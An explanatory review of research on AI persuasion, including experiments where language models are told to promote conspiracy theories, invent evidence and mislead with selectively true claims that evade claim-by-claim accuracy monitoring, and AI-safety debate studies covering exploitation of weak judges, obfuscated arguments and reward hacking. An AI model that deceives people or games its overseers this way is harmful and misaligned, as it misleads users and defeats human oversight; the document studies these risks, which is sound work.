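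To test whether this explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues had it aim for replies of about 51 words and wait around 92 seconds before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. People talked to the constrained AI for about as long as to the unconstrained one, so the unconstrained AI's lead didn't come just from holding their attention for more exchanges. Because the experiment changed reply length and delay together, it doesn't show which mattered more.

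The constrained AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and the unconstrained AI made about 37. Across 13 combinations of persuader and experiment, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had "lied or made things up". They also felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate claims as from the accurate ones.

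The number of claims only partly explains persuasiveness. Judging by the coaching figures, the debaters made between four and five claims per conversation after coaching. The constrained AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as they were. Good debaters may have chosen their claims better. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared people with AI, including the constrained AI, at the same number of claims, people were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance.

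A rival explanation is that machines persuade better because they sound more certain. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) attributed part of a model's advantage over paid human persuaders to emphatic words such as "completely" and "absolutely". In the newer experiments, the AI used fewer of these words than people did, and controlling for them did not reduce its advantage.

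The gap should be smaller in spoken conversation, since nobody can listen to 294 words in a second. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by the political scientist Ethan Busby and colleagues, published in *PNAS*. In May and June 2025, an AI caller tried to change the views of about 4,300 American adults on spending for either national defence or aid to the poor. According to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (Век, 2026), a Russian newspaper report, the calls lasted two to three minutes, GPT-4o supplied the arguments, and on average people moved towards the AI's position. At a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the two sides together would exchange 300 to 450 words, about a quarter of what the AI alone typically sent in the text experiments.

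Busby's team tested whether male-sounding AI voices persuade better than female-sounding ones. Their summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, reports no overall difference, though female-sounding voices were somewhat less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. The experiment shows that AI can persuade by voice and not only in text, but it included no human callers, so it can't show whether a machine still persuades better than a person over the phone.

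### Getting people to give money

People can change an answer on a questionnaire without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Participants who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group. Those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, more than three times the increase from canvassers. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more.

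The sums were tiny, and the canvassers may have been at a disadvantage. They had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but probably not by text. They could not smile at people, and the software prevented them from pasting in prepared answers. The result rules out that people merely tell a chatbot what they think is expected and then donate nothing.

### Replying to a machine by hand

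In these conditions, a person replying at human speed is outmatched, whichever side is right. The experiments mostly concerned policy, where neither side is simply true, so they don't show whether being true makes a case more persuasive. They do show how large that advantage would have to be when an unconstrained AI argues for a false claim and a person writes the true answer by hand. A champion debater would need an advantage of four or five points to match the AI, and an ordinary volunteer would need about eight.

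This assumes that the same gap appears on questions of fact, and it may not. Some claims can be settled in one sentence. A county clerk who can write "voting is still at the school" and attach the official notice hardly needs 294 words. Volume probably matters most in disputes where each side can keep adding evidence, such as whether a vaccine is safe or a candidate is corrupt. People correcting false claims can also use the same advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could argue people either into or out of conspiracy theories. If both sides have the same model, the gap closes, but ordinary citizens lose most of the role that Brandeis imagined for them.

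Each conversation in these experiments also had only one persuader, with no opponent to point out a dubious claim or a missing fact. The effects of two opposing cases may not simply subtract when people hear both, so a debater's reply might undo more or less than 8.3 of the AI's 13 points. For example, someone who learns that three of the AI's claims were invented might discard the other 34 as well. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might do considerably better with the same 54 words.

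A slower speaker could attack the machine's credibility instead of its arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warning people that ChatGPT was politically biased reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. But ChatGPT was correcting economic misconceptions, so the warning made those corrections less effective. Knowing that the other party is a machine seems to be a weak defence, since the voters in the *Nature* study knew that an AI would try to persuade them and it still shifted their views.

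### Time and attention

The effects fade, but some last for months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the contest with human experts again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

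A campaign that talks to voters in the spring would therefore have little effect left by November unless it talked to them again. Nobody measured the effect after a week, the interval that matters most for a lie told shortly before an election. But if more than a third of the effect remains after a month, a good deal of it probably lasts the few days until the vote.

Getting people to listen is much harder. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures the opinions of people who were required to see the persuasive material. The participants in the contest with human experts had signed up for online surveys, earned about £12 an hour and spent a median of 14 minutes per conversation on subjects that someone else had chosen. People who would never volunteer for such a conversation may respond differently.

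*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments from which researchers estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods, though the traditional methods are still easier to scale up. Generating the chatbot's text costs almost nothing, so most of the $48 to $75 must go on getting voters into the conversation. Even $48 is 120 times the 40 cents assumed earlier for making a false claim with AI.

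## Experiments that compare true and false arguments made by machines

The policy questions in the contest between AI and human experts could not show whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. Testing this requires a persuader who argues with equal skill for a true conclusion with some people and a false one with others. Humans find this hard, but a language model will usually argue either side with the same fluency. Costello and colleagues relied on this ability in four experiments on conspiracy theories, with 3,996 participants in total.

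Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a model that the researchers had randomly assigned to argue that the theory was true or that it was false, and rated their belief again. The researchers chose people who were unsure because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, so talking sceptics into a theory and believers out of it would have compared different people as well as different arguments.

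The conspiracy theories are an imperfect proxy for false claims, because some conspiracies are real. Common choices included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the origins of COVID-19 and the idea that the September 11 attacks were an inside job.

### When the model may lie

In Study 1, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had trained to drop its safeguards. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose 13.6 points on average when the model argued for a theory and fell 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference in size between these changes was small enough to be due to chance.

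One participant began with a belief of 49 in the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model described supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings of barium and aluminium in the air. The participant finished at 99 and wrote that everyone needed to stand up and help bring about change.

The balance varied by topic. On the September 11 attacks, belief rose 19 points in one condition and fell 26 in the other, while on COVID-19 it rose 20.5 and fell 17.5. On election manipulation it rose 13.6 and fell only 5.6, but just 56 people chose that topic and the fall was not statistically significant. It would be worrying if a larger sample showed the same pattern, because quick corrections matter most in elections.

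Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 people and the ordinary GPT-4o, which promoted the theories just as readily despite OpenAI's safeguards. Belief rose 11.9 points when the model argued for a theory and fell 12.9 when it argued against one. Costello and colleagues again could not distinguish the sizes of the two effects.

Neither study had a control group that chatted about something unrelated, so each effect is the change in belief from before the conversation to after it. If thinking about a theory for a few minutes made people two points more sceptical whatever the model wrote, then in Study 1 the arguments for a theory would have raised belief by 15.6 points and the arguments against it would have lowered belief by 10.1. The evidence therefore rules out a large advantage for true arguments more firmly than it shows that true and false arguments are equally persuasive.

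The effects also look very large in standard deviations, at 1.05 for the fall in Study 1, partly because everyone started out unsure. Their first ratings were therefore close together, with a standard deviation of only about 11.5 points. Using the standard deviation of 25 points assumed earlier, the fall would be about 0.48 standard deviations, somewhat more than the averages for human corrections of political or scientific claims.

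The model moved some people much further than others. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four studies, the gap between the two directions was 39.1 points among the most easily swayed quarter of people and 17.5 among the least easily swayed quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, while frequent users of AI moved less. More educated people were slightly less susceptible. Political views, age and religiosity had no reliable connection with susceptibility, so a campaign could not identify the easiest targets from party registration alone.

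### Whether people preferred the model that misled them

Listeners in Study 1 did not seem to notice anything wrong with the false arguments. They rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and as containing more that was new to them (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14). They also found the model more collaborative when it promoted a theory, and about equally unbiased whether it argued for or against one. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading kind.

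Some of this probably has little to do with truth. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so a model arguing for one agreed with them, while a model arguing against it challenged their judgement. Whatever the cause, a company could not tell from user ratings that its chatbot was misleading people this way.

One sentence in the July 2026 version of the paper appears to contradict these results. In it, Costello and colleagues pool data from all four studies, including only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, and report that participants rated the AI 0.23 standard deviations higher when it was debunking. But in the discussion section, they write that people preferred the model that promoted conspiracies.

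The other figures suggest that the pooled sentence has the direction reversed. In Studies 1 and 2, participants rated the conspiracy-promoting model higher on argument strength, new information and collaborativeness, by 0.28 to 0.42 standard deviations. For the pooled average to favour debunking by 0.23, participants in Study 4 would have had to prefer the debunking model by more than a whole standard deviation, which would have been among the paper's most striking findings. The pooled gap in trust, 0.09, is also almost the same size as the gaps in Studies 1 and 2, which favoured the conspiracy-promoting model. In the paper, "bunking" means promoting a conspiracy theory, so someone probably wrote "debunking" by mistake.

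### Limiting the model to true statements

In Study 3, with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade as hard as it could, but added an instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it was on. Arguments against conspiracy theories were as persuasive as they were without this instruction, but arguments for them were much less persuasive.

In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was told to promote a theory, it did not. It often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model promoted the theory as instructed, but had only 64% of the effect that the same model had in Study 2.

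These figures imply an overall rise of a little over 4 points, compared with 11.9 without the constraint. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the conversations in which the model didn't comply, but a rough calculation suggests that weaker arguments in the other conversations contributed about as much. For the 14.8% of participants whose conversations were non-compliant, an expected rise of 11.9 points became a fall of 14.4, which accounts for about 3.9 points of the overall drop. The weaker arguments account for about 3.7. This assumes that the theories the model wouldn't defend were otherwise as easy to promote as the rest.

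So truth had an advantage once the model had to stick to it. When Costello and colleagues compared only theories for which the model would argue either side, the case against was still about 3 points more persuasive. That comparison was exploratory and only just statistically significant, so it needs repeating. The advantage also differs from the one Milton had in mind, because it did not depend on listeners recognising the truth. The instruction to be truthful kept the model from using some of the best material for the theories before the conversation began.

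### Misleading people with true statements

A model allowed to state only facts can still mislead by choosing which facts to state. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. Suppose a post before the Tuesday election says accurately that people voted at the library two years ago, that builders have been working at the school this autumn, and that county staff carried boxes into the library on Friday. A reader will probably conclude that voting has moved from the school to the library, although the builders have finished and the boxes contained books.

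A fact-checker who checks each statement separately will mark all three as true. Only the conclusion is false, and the post never states it. Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between local truth (the accuracy of each claim) and global truth (the accuracy of what the claims together lead people to believe).

The researchers had a model with web search score the claims in the first three studies from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Each conversation contained about 40 claims. Even the model without safeguards, which was free to invent claims, mostly did not invent them. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, 26.5% of its claims scored below 40, compared with 11.8% when it argued against one.

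In the quarter of misleading conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, nearly as much as in the full samples. In Study 3 it rose by 5.1 points. Each of these groups had only about 100 people, and the most accurate conversations may have been about theories with more real evidence. But a monitoring system that averaged the accuracy scores of individual claims would have rated these conversations highest, even though they misled people almost as much as the others did.

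To catch paltering, a checker has to work out what a reader will conclude and then find the missing fact that would change that conclusion. In the library example, the checker has to find out what was in the boxes, while the person who wrote the post only had to leave it out. Paltering therefore widens the gap between the effort needed to mislead people and the effort needed to correct them. The checker also can't use the simplest reply, that the claim is false.

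### Four newer models

Study 4 had 1,272 participants and used four of the most capable models available at the time, with their normal safeguards. The prompt allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the participant's theory.

| Model | Change in belief, in points | Conversations in which it complied | Share of its claims that were false |
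|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

When told to argue against the conspiracy theories, Claude lowered belief in them by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude was somewhat better at promoting the theories than at debunking them, while Gemini was better at debunking.

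Among the three models that usually complied, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most. The margins of error overlap and three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the order fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the number of claims matters more than whether they are accurate.

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. Participants it was supposed to mislead ended up believing the theory considerably less than before. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had promoted the theories readily, so a developer can change this willingness. The other three companies' models show that greater capability alone doesn't remove it. All four models have since had successors, which may behave differently.

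### How many people a correction has to reach

For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected the deception. In the first three studies, they told participants who had talked with a conspiracy-promoting model, immediately after the conversation, that it had deceived them. These participants then talked with a second model, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted its false claims in detail. This lowered belief by 19.2 points in Study 1, leaving participants about 6 points more sceptical than at the start, and by 15.4 points in Study 2, also to below the starting level.

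These figures make it possible to estimate the reach condition. Suppose a model misleads a large group, raising average belief by 13.6 points, and a correction then lowers belief by 19.2 points among those who receive it. To bring the group's average back to where it began, the correction must reach

13.6 ÷ 19.2 = 71%

of the people who were misled. With the figures from Study 2, the share is 11.9 ÷ 15.4, or 77%. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, an earlier version of the paper, gives smaller corrections of 17.7 and 14.6 points, and with those the shares would be 77% and 82%.

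Restoring average belief is a lenient standard. Of 1,000 misled people, about 710 would end up more sceptical than they started, and the other 290 would remain as misled as before. These errors cancel out in the average but not when people vote. A correction that reached 40% of the group, the figure assumed for the county clerk, would leave average belief 5.9 points too high. One that reached 3%, the share of readers on untrustworthy sites who also saw the fact-check, would reduce the 13.6-point rise by less than 1 point.

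The calculation assumes that the correction comes immediately, that people pay full attention to it, and that the effects of the lie and the correction don't fade. It also assumes that the people reached are as easy to correct as those in the experiment. Few corrections outside a laboratory meet these conditions. A weak correction could fall short even if everyone saw it. If it lowered belief by only 10 points, average belief would remain 3.6 points too high.

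The notice of deception may matter most. The people running the study told participants that the first model had misled them, which is about as authoritative as a warning can be. A fact-checker replying to a stranger's chatbot can seldom prove that someone set it up to deceive, and the chatbot's owner can deny it. The experiments don't separate the effect of the notice from the effect of the rebuttal. The larger size of the correction, 19.2 points against 13.6, therefore doesn't show that truth has an advantage. The true argument came last, was made with access to the earlier transcript, and was accompanied by an announcement that the first model had been deceptive. Nobody tested the reverse order, with an honest conversation first and a false "correction" after it.

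In Study 4, when people who had talked with an honest debunking model also had a corrective conversation afterwards, the effect of the debunking persisted. This gives some reassurance about a worry Alito and Littau might have had, that a second check would make people distrust what they had correctly learned.

Because the researchers corrected everyone immediately, the studies can't show how long a conspiracy belief created by a machine would last if no one challenged it.

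### Correcting beliefs that people already hold

The participants in these four studies started out undecided, but a fact-checker often faces people who already believe the claim. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered the particular evidence each person found convincing. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The 20% is a share of the starting level, so someone who began at 80 would typically end at 64, still leaning towards the theory.

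The researchers reasoned in the full manuscript that earlier corrections had failed because believers hold different versions of a conspiracy theory for different reasons, so no single text can answer them all. A model can draw on enough information about enough subjects to respond to each version. Dollman (2025) notes in *Debunkbot Analysis* that participants' belief in conspiracy theories they had not discussed also fell.

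In June 2026 *Science*, which published the paper, warned readers of problems with its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the manuscript described, and that a coding error had put stray spliced rows into the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results with the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The study's public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, gained correction files in September, and its abstract now lists 2,044 believers in the main analyses, 146 fewer than in the original.

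New experiments are more reassuring than a reanalysis of the original data. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Nyhan had once proposed that corrections backfire, and he had no part in the original study, so his replications count for more than most of the follow-up trials, which share several researchers with that study.

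Those follow-ups mainly help explain why the conversations work. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the debunking conversation among 1,297 people, and the effect held in most of them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested with 955 people whether the effect depends on knowing that the other party is a machine. It doesn't seem to, since the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The conversations work mainly through facts and evidence, which is encouraging for people who correct false claims, though few of them could produce so many relevant facts so quickly.

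Some trials dealt with beliefs closely tied to people's identity. For *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. In some conversations the model tailored its facts to the participant's own claim, and in others it tailored its arguments to the participant's values. Both approaches reduced confidence in the claim, compared with an unrelated conversation and with a bare statement that the claim was wrong. There was no significant difference between the two, much as Hackenburg and colleagues had found that appeals to a listener's values add little.

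The strongest deniers changed their minds the most, which is evidence against the idea that facts can't persuade committed partisans. It doesn't prove that they were especially open to argument, because they also had the most room to change.

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues (2025) studied 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six conspiracy theories about Jews. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to debunk the theory in conversation with one group. A second group chatted with the model about working from home, and a third read that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking conversations reduced belief substantially more than either alternative. The ADL, the anti-hate organisation that supported the study, describes the reduction as durable.

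The conversation also led participants who had viewed Jews unfavourably to view them more favourably. In the 2016 experiment on Trump's crime claims, by contrast, people accepted the correction but didn't change their opinion of him. Correcting a false belief may be more likely to change an opinion that is based on that belief, such as a dislike of Jews based on a supposed plot.

In both the election and the antisemitism trials, telling people only that they were wrong was less effective than explaining why. This comparison is useful to platforms and election officials because a short warning label is the easiest correction to produce.

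All these theories were old enough to have a large record of evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an attempt to debunk newer ones, in the days after someone tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The 789 participants included people with conspiratorial views of the shooting, who had a five-turn conversation with a model. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that the researchers have shown that chatbots can counter such theories while they are still emerging. This matters for Brandeis's requirement that there be time to answer. But a model trained before the event must be given the facts or be able to search for them.

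### Large shifts and public posts

Truth therefore has no detectable advantage in average belief when the model is free to lie. Two other measurements in Costello and colleagues seem more favorable to truth.

In Study 1, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, at least twice the share who moved that far when it argued in favour. Moderate shifts of 10 or 20 points were more common when it argued in favour. Arguments for a theory persuaded many people that it might be true, while arguments against it persuaded fewer people but led more of them to abandon it. Study 4 found the same pattern. This difference could matter in practice, because a voter who becomes slightly more suspicious of the school may still go there, while one who becomes nearly certain that the suspicion is right will not.

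Part of the difference may come from the rating scale. Participants in Study 1 started at about 55 out of 100, so their ratings had more room to fall than to rise. A typical participant could fall by 40 points by finishing at 15, but to rise by 40 they would have had to finish at 95, close to complete certainty. Comparing only people who began at exactly 50 would remove this imbalance. Until someone does that, the large shifts are only weak evidence that truth has an advantage.

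Study 4 also measured what people would post. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. After a conversation with a model promoting the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. With GPT-5.2, the share who would publish a supporting post fell by 20.8 points.

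In conversations where the model complied, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did. In the full sample the ratio was 28 to one, mostly because GPT-5.2's refusals pushed the effect of promotion close to zero.

Belief moved about equally in both directions, so it doesn't explain the gap, which appeared even among people whose belief had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about publishing something that might be false, because being caught damages their reputation. If so, someone who comes to suspect a plot may keep quiet about it, while someone who has just learned why the theory is wrong is willing to tell others. That would help with the supply and reach conditions, since each successful correction would produce more people prepared to pass it on.

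These posts were imaginary. The researchers cite evidence that stated intentions to share predict real sharing fairly well, but an intention stated immediately after a conversation may not last until the person next opens an app. If the advantage comes from people protecting their reputations, it also doesn't protect against someone who posts the false version from automated accounts, since they don't need to persuade anyone to share it.

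## Experiments in which AI systems debate before a judge

In the persuasion experiments described so far, nobody answered the machine while it was making its case. AI researchers have also tested a setting in which two equally capable systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides which is right. They were studying scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The design is also close to an ideal case of counterspeech, because an equally skilled opponent can rebut every false claim immediately.

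### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through a game. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which is nearly the reverse of Brandolini's law. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test, but suggest it might be true because the judge has to follow only the step on which the two sides finally disagree, not the whole argument.

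They illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can't count them all but can add, and can check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to give a separate total for each half of the range. If the totals add up to 170, at least one is wrong, and Bob, her opponent, points to it. Alice then has to split that half, and so on. After about ten splits, the debaters disagree about only one number, which the judge checks. A million numbers would take about 20 splits. With perfect play, Alice does best by giving the right total at the start.

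Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple program, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, it was right 88.9% of the time.

That result came from a version of the experiment in which the liar had to name a false digit in advance. When the liar could win by getting the judge to choose any wrong digit, accuracy was only 74.4%. Many propagandists have this freedom, since they may not care which false story people believe. The debaters also couldn't forge pixels. Like the speakers in Milgrom and Roberts's model, they could only choose which evidence to show.

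### Questions about a text the judge cannot read

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with two alternatives. In one, the judge gets no help. In the other, called consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Human judges chose correctly 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser and 88% with two debaters. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. The two debaters together had the same number of words as the lone adviser, so the judges didn't do better with debaters just because they had more to read.

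When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. But the judges became less accurate when lone advisers were made more persuasive. If this holds more widely, better persuaders are dangerous mainly when nobody argues against them.

However, a tool marked every quotation that came from the story, and the judges knew to trust only those. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a dishonest debater could have invented another version of the story. Their result is good evidence for debate with verified sources, but arguments on social media usually have much less verification.

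### When nothing is hidden

Part of debate's benefit came from giving judges information they lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser across these tasks. When the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, judges also did better with a debate than with no help, though they did better still when they read the text themselves. Without such a text, debate had little or no advantage over answering alone.

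Kenton and colleagues point out that the single adviser is a low standard for debate to beat, because that adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. A voter who can look up their official polling place may do better to do so than to listen to two AI systems debate where it is.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when a critic helps an AI judge that can see the whole problem. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it.

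Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. These findings are encouraging for counterspeech because a single good reply is much easier to supply than an argument that continues until one side gives up.

Most of these studies only instruct existing models to debate, but the original proposal was to train models through debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that this training made models less likely to get high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

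### Claims about which people already have opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment most like a public dispute. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, citing sources, and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for an assigned answer.

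Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The single-adviser average combines accurate and misleading advisers, but Rahman and colleagues report session counts that can be used to separate them.

| What participants heard | Correct before | Correct after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% | +22 |
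| One adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% | −24 |
| Both sides | 63% | 70% | +7 |

So the two persuaders mostly cancelled each other out, with a net effect in favour of the truth. People who heard both sides did far better than those who heard only the false side, but worse than those who heard only the true side.

The accurate lone adviser persuaded 75% of the people who had started out wrong, while the misleading one persuaded 51% of those who had started out right. The two look equally powerful in the table because more people began with the right answer, which gave the misleading adviser more minds to change. These rates suggest that truth had an advantage even without a debate, which Costello and colleagues did not find when their model was free to lie. Access to scientific sources may explain the difference, or people who started out wrong may have been less sure of their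 answers.

Sceptics and people with mainstream views both gained about 7 points from debate. But sceptics also gained 5 points from the single adviser, so the evidence that debate is better for them is weak.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied prior beliefs about less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with one adviser.

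The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so some improvement was likely even if people had merely become unsure and guessed again. In a related test, participants who watched a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject scored 58.4%, which was not clearly better than guessing.

Combining people's judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues counted each group's answers as votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting participants discuss the question among themselves afterwards did not raise accuracy further.

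Debate could make weaker AI judges less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A platform that used a cheap model to judge debates could therefore do more harm than one that had the model answer without them.

None of these studies measured how hearing two competing AI persuaders affects people's opinions on policy or candidates. *Bias in the Mirror* (2024) had people read AI debates on subjects such as religion and the economy, but its 20 readers were too few for a reliable estimate. Whether persuasive effects cancel out on questions with no agreed answer therefore remains largely untested.

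### Rhetoric and speaking order

A judge can hear both sides and still decide for the wrong reasons. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: it argued at greater length, used jargon, committed logical fallacies or ordered its material so that early impressions would dominate.

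These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average trick would probably have a smaller effect. About 30% of participants could tell which side had been manipulated, and they chose that side less often than other participants did. Liu and colleagues conclude that showing people competing arguments would not necessarily protect them from persuasion.

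The models were told to use the tricks, but a model may also discover such methods through training. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which debaters trained to win before a weaker AI judge learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

In the detective study, participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If speaking order caused this gap, corrections would be at a disadvantage, because they come second by definition. But the order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the gap may instead reflect two stories being harder than the other two. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found an advantage for whoever spoke second, so the evidence doesn't yet show which position is better.

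### Arguments too long to check

In the prime-counting game, Bob could always find the false total. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges, in which a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

An example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) relies on the fact that a computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The dishonest debater can do this without knowing where the error is. The honest debater knows that the number is not prime, but to show which range contains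 a factor, they would have to find one, and no efficient method for this was known when the paper appeared.

This is a stronger form of the asymmetry between production and refutation, because refutation is harder even though both sides have the same abilities and information. Someone who argues from hundreds of studies that a vaccine is dangerous might gain a similar advantage, since a critic may have good reason to reject the conclusion long before finding which studies are wrong.

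The 2025 paper proposes a game in which the honest side no longer has to find the error. One debater, the prover, divides an argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover can dispute an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate then moves to a disputed claim.

In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't improve on these estimates, because it doesn't know which range contains a factor. But on those estimates, one range should contain a factor, so the judge has no good reason to accept that none does.

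The proof requires true answers to have stable arguments, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An honest argument with 1,000 steps, all of which had to be certain, would fail just as the dishonest one does. The approach also requires debaters who play well and a judge who can check the smallest claims. The proof is a mathematical result and doesn't show that people would be persuaded. A fact-checker who wrote that one of a campaign's 1,000 claims was probably false, but couldn't say which, might convince very few readers.

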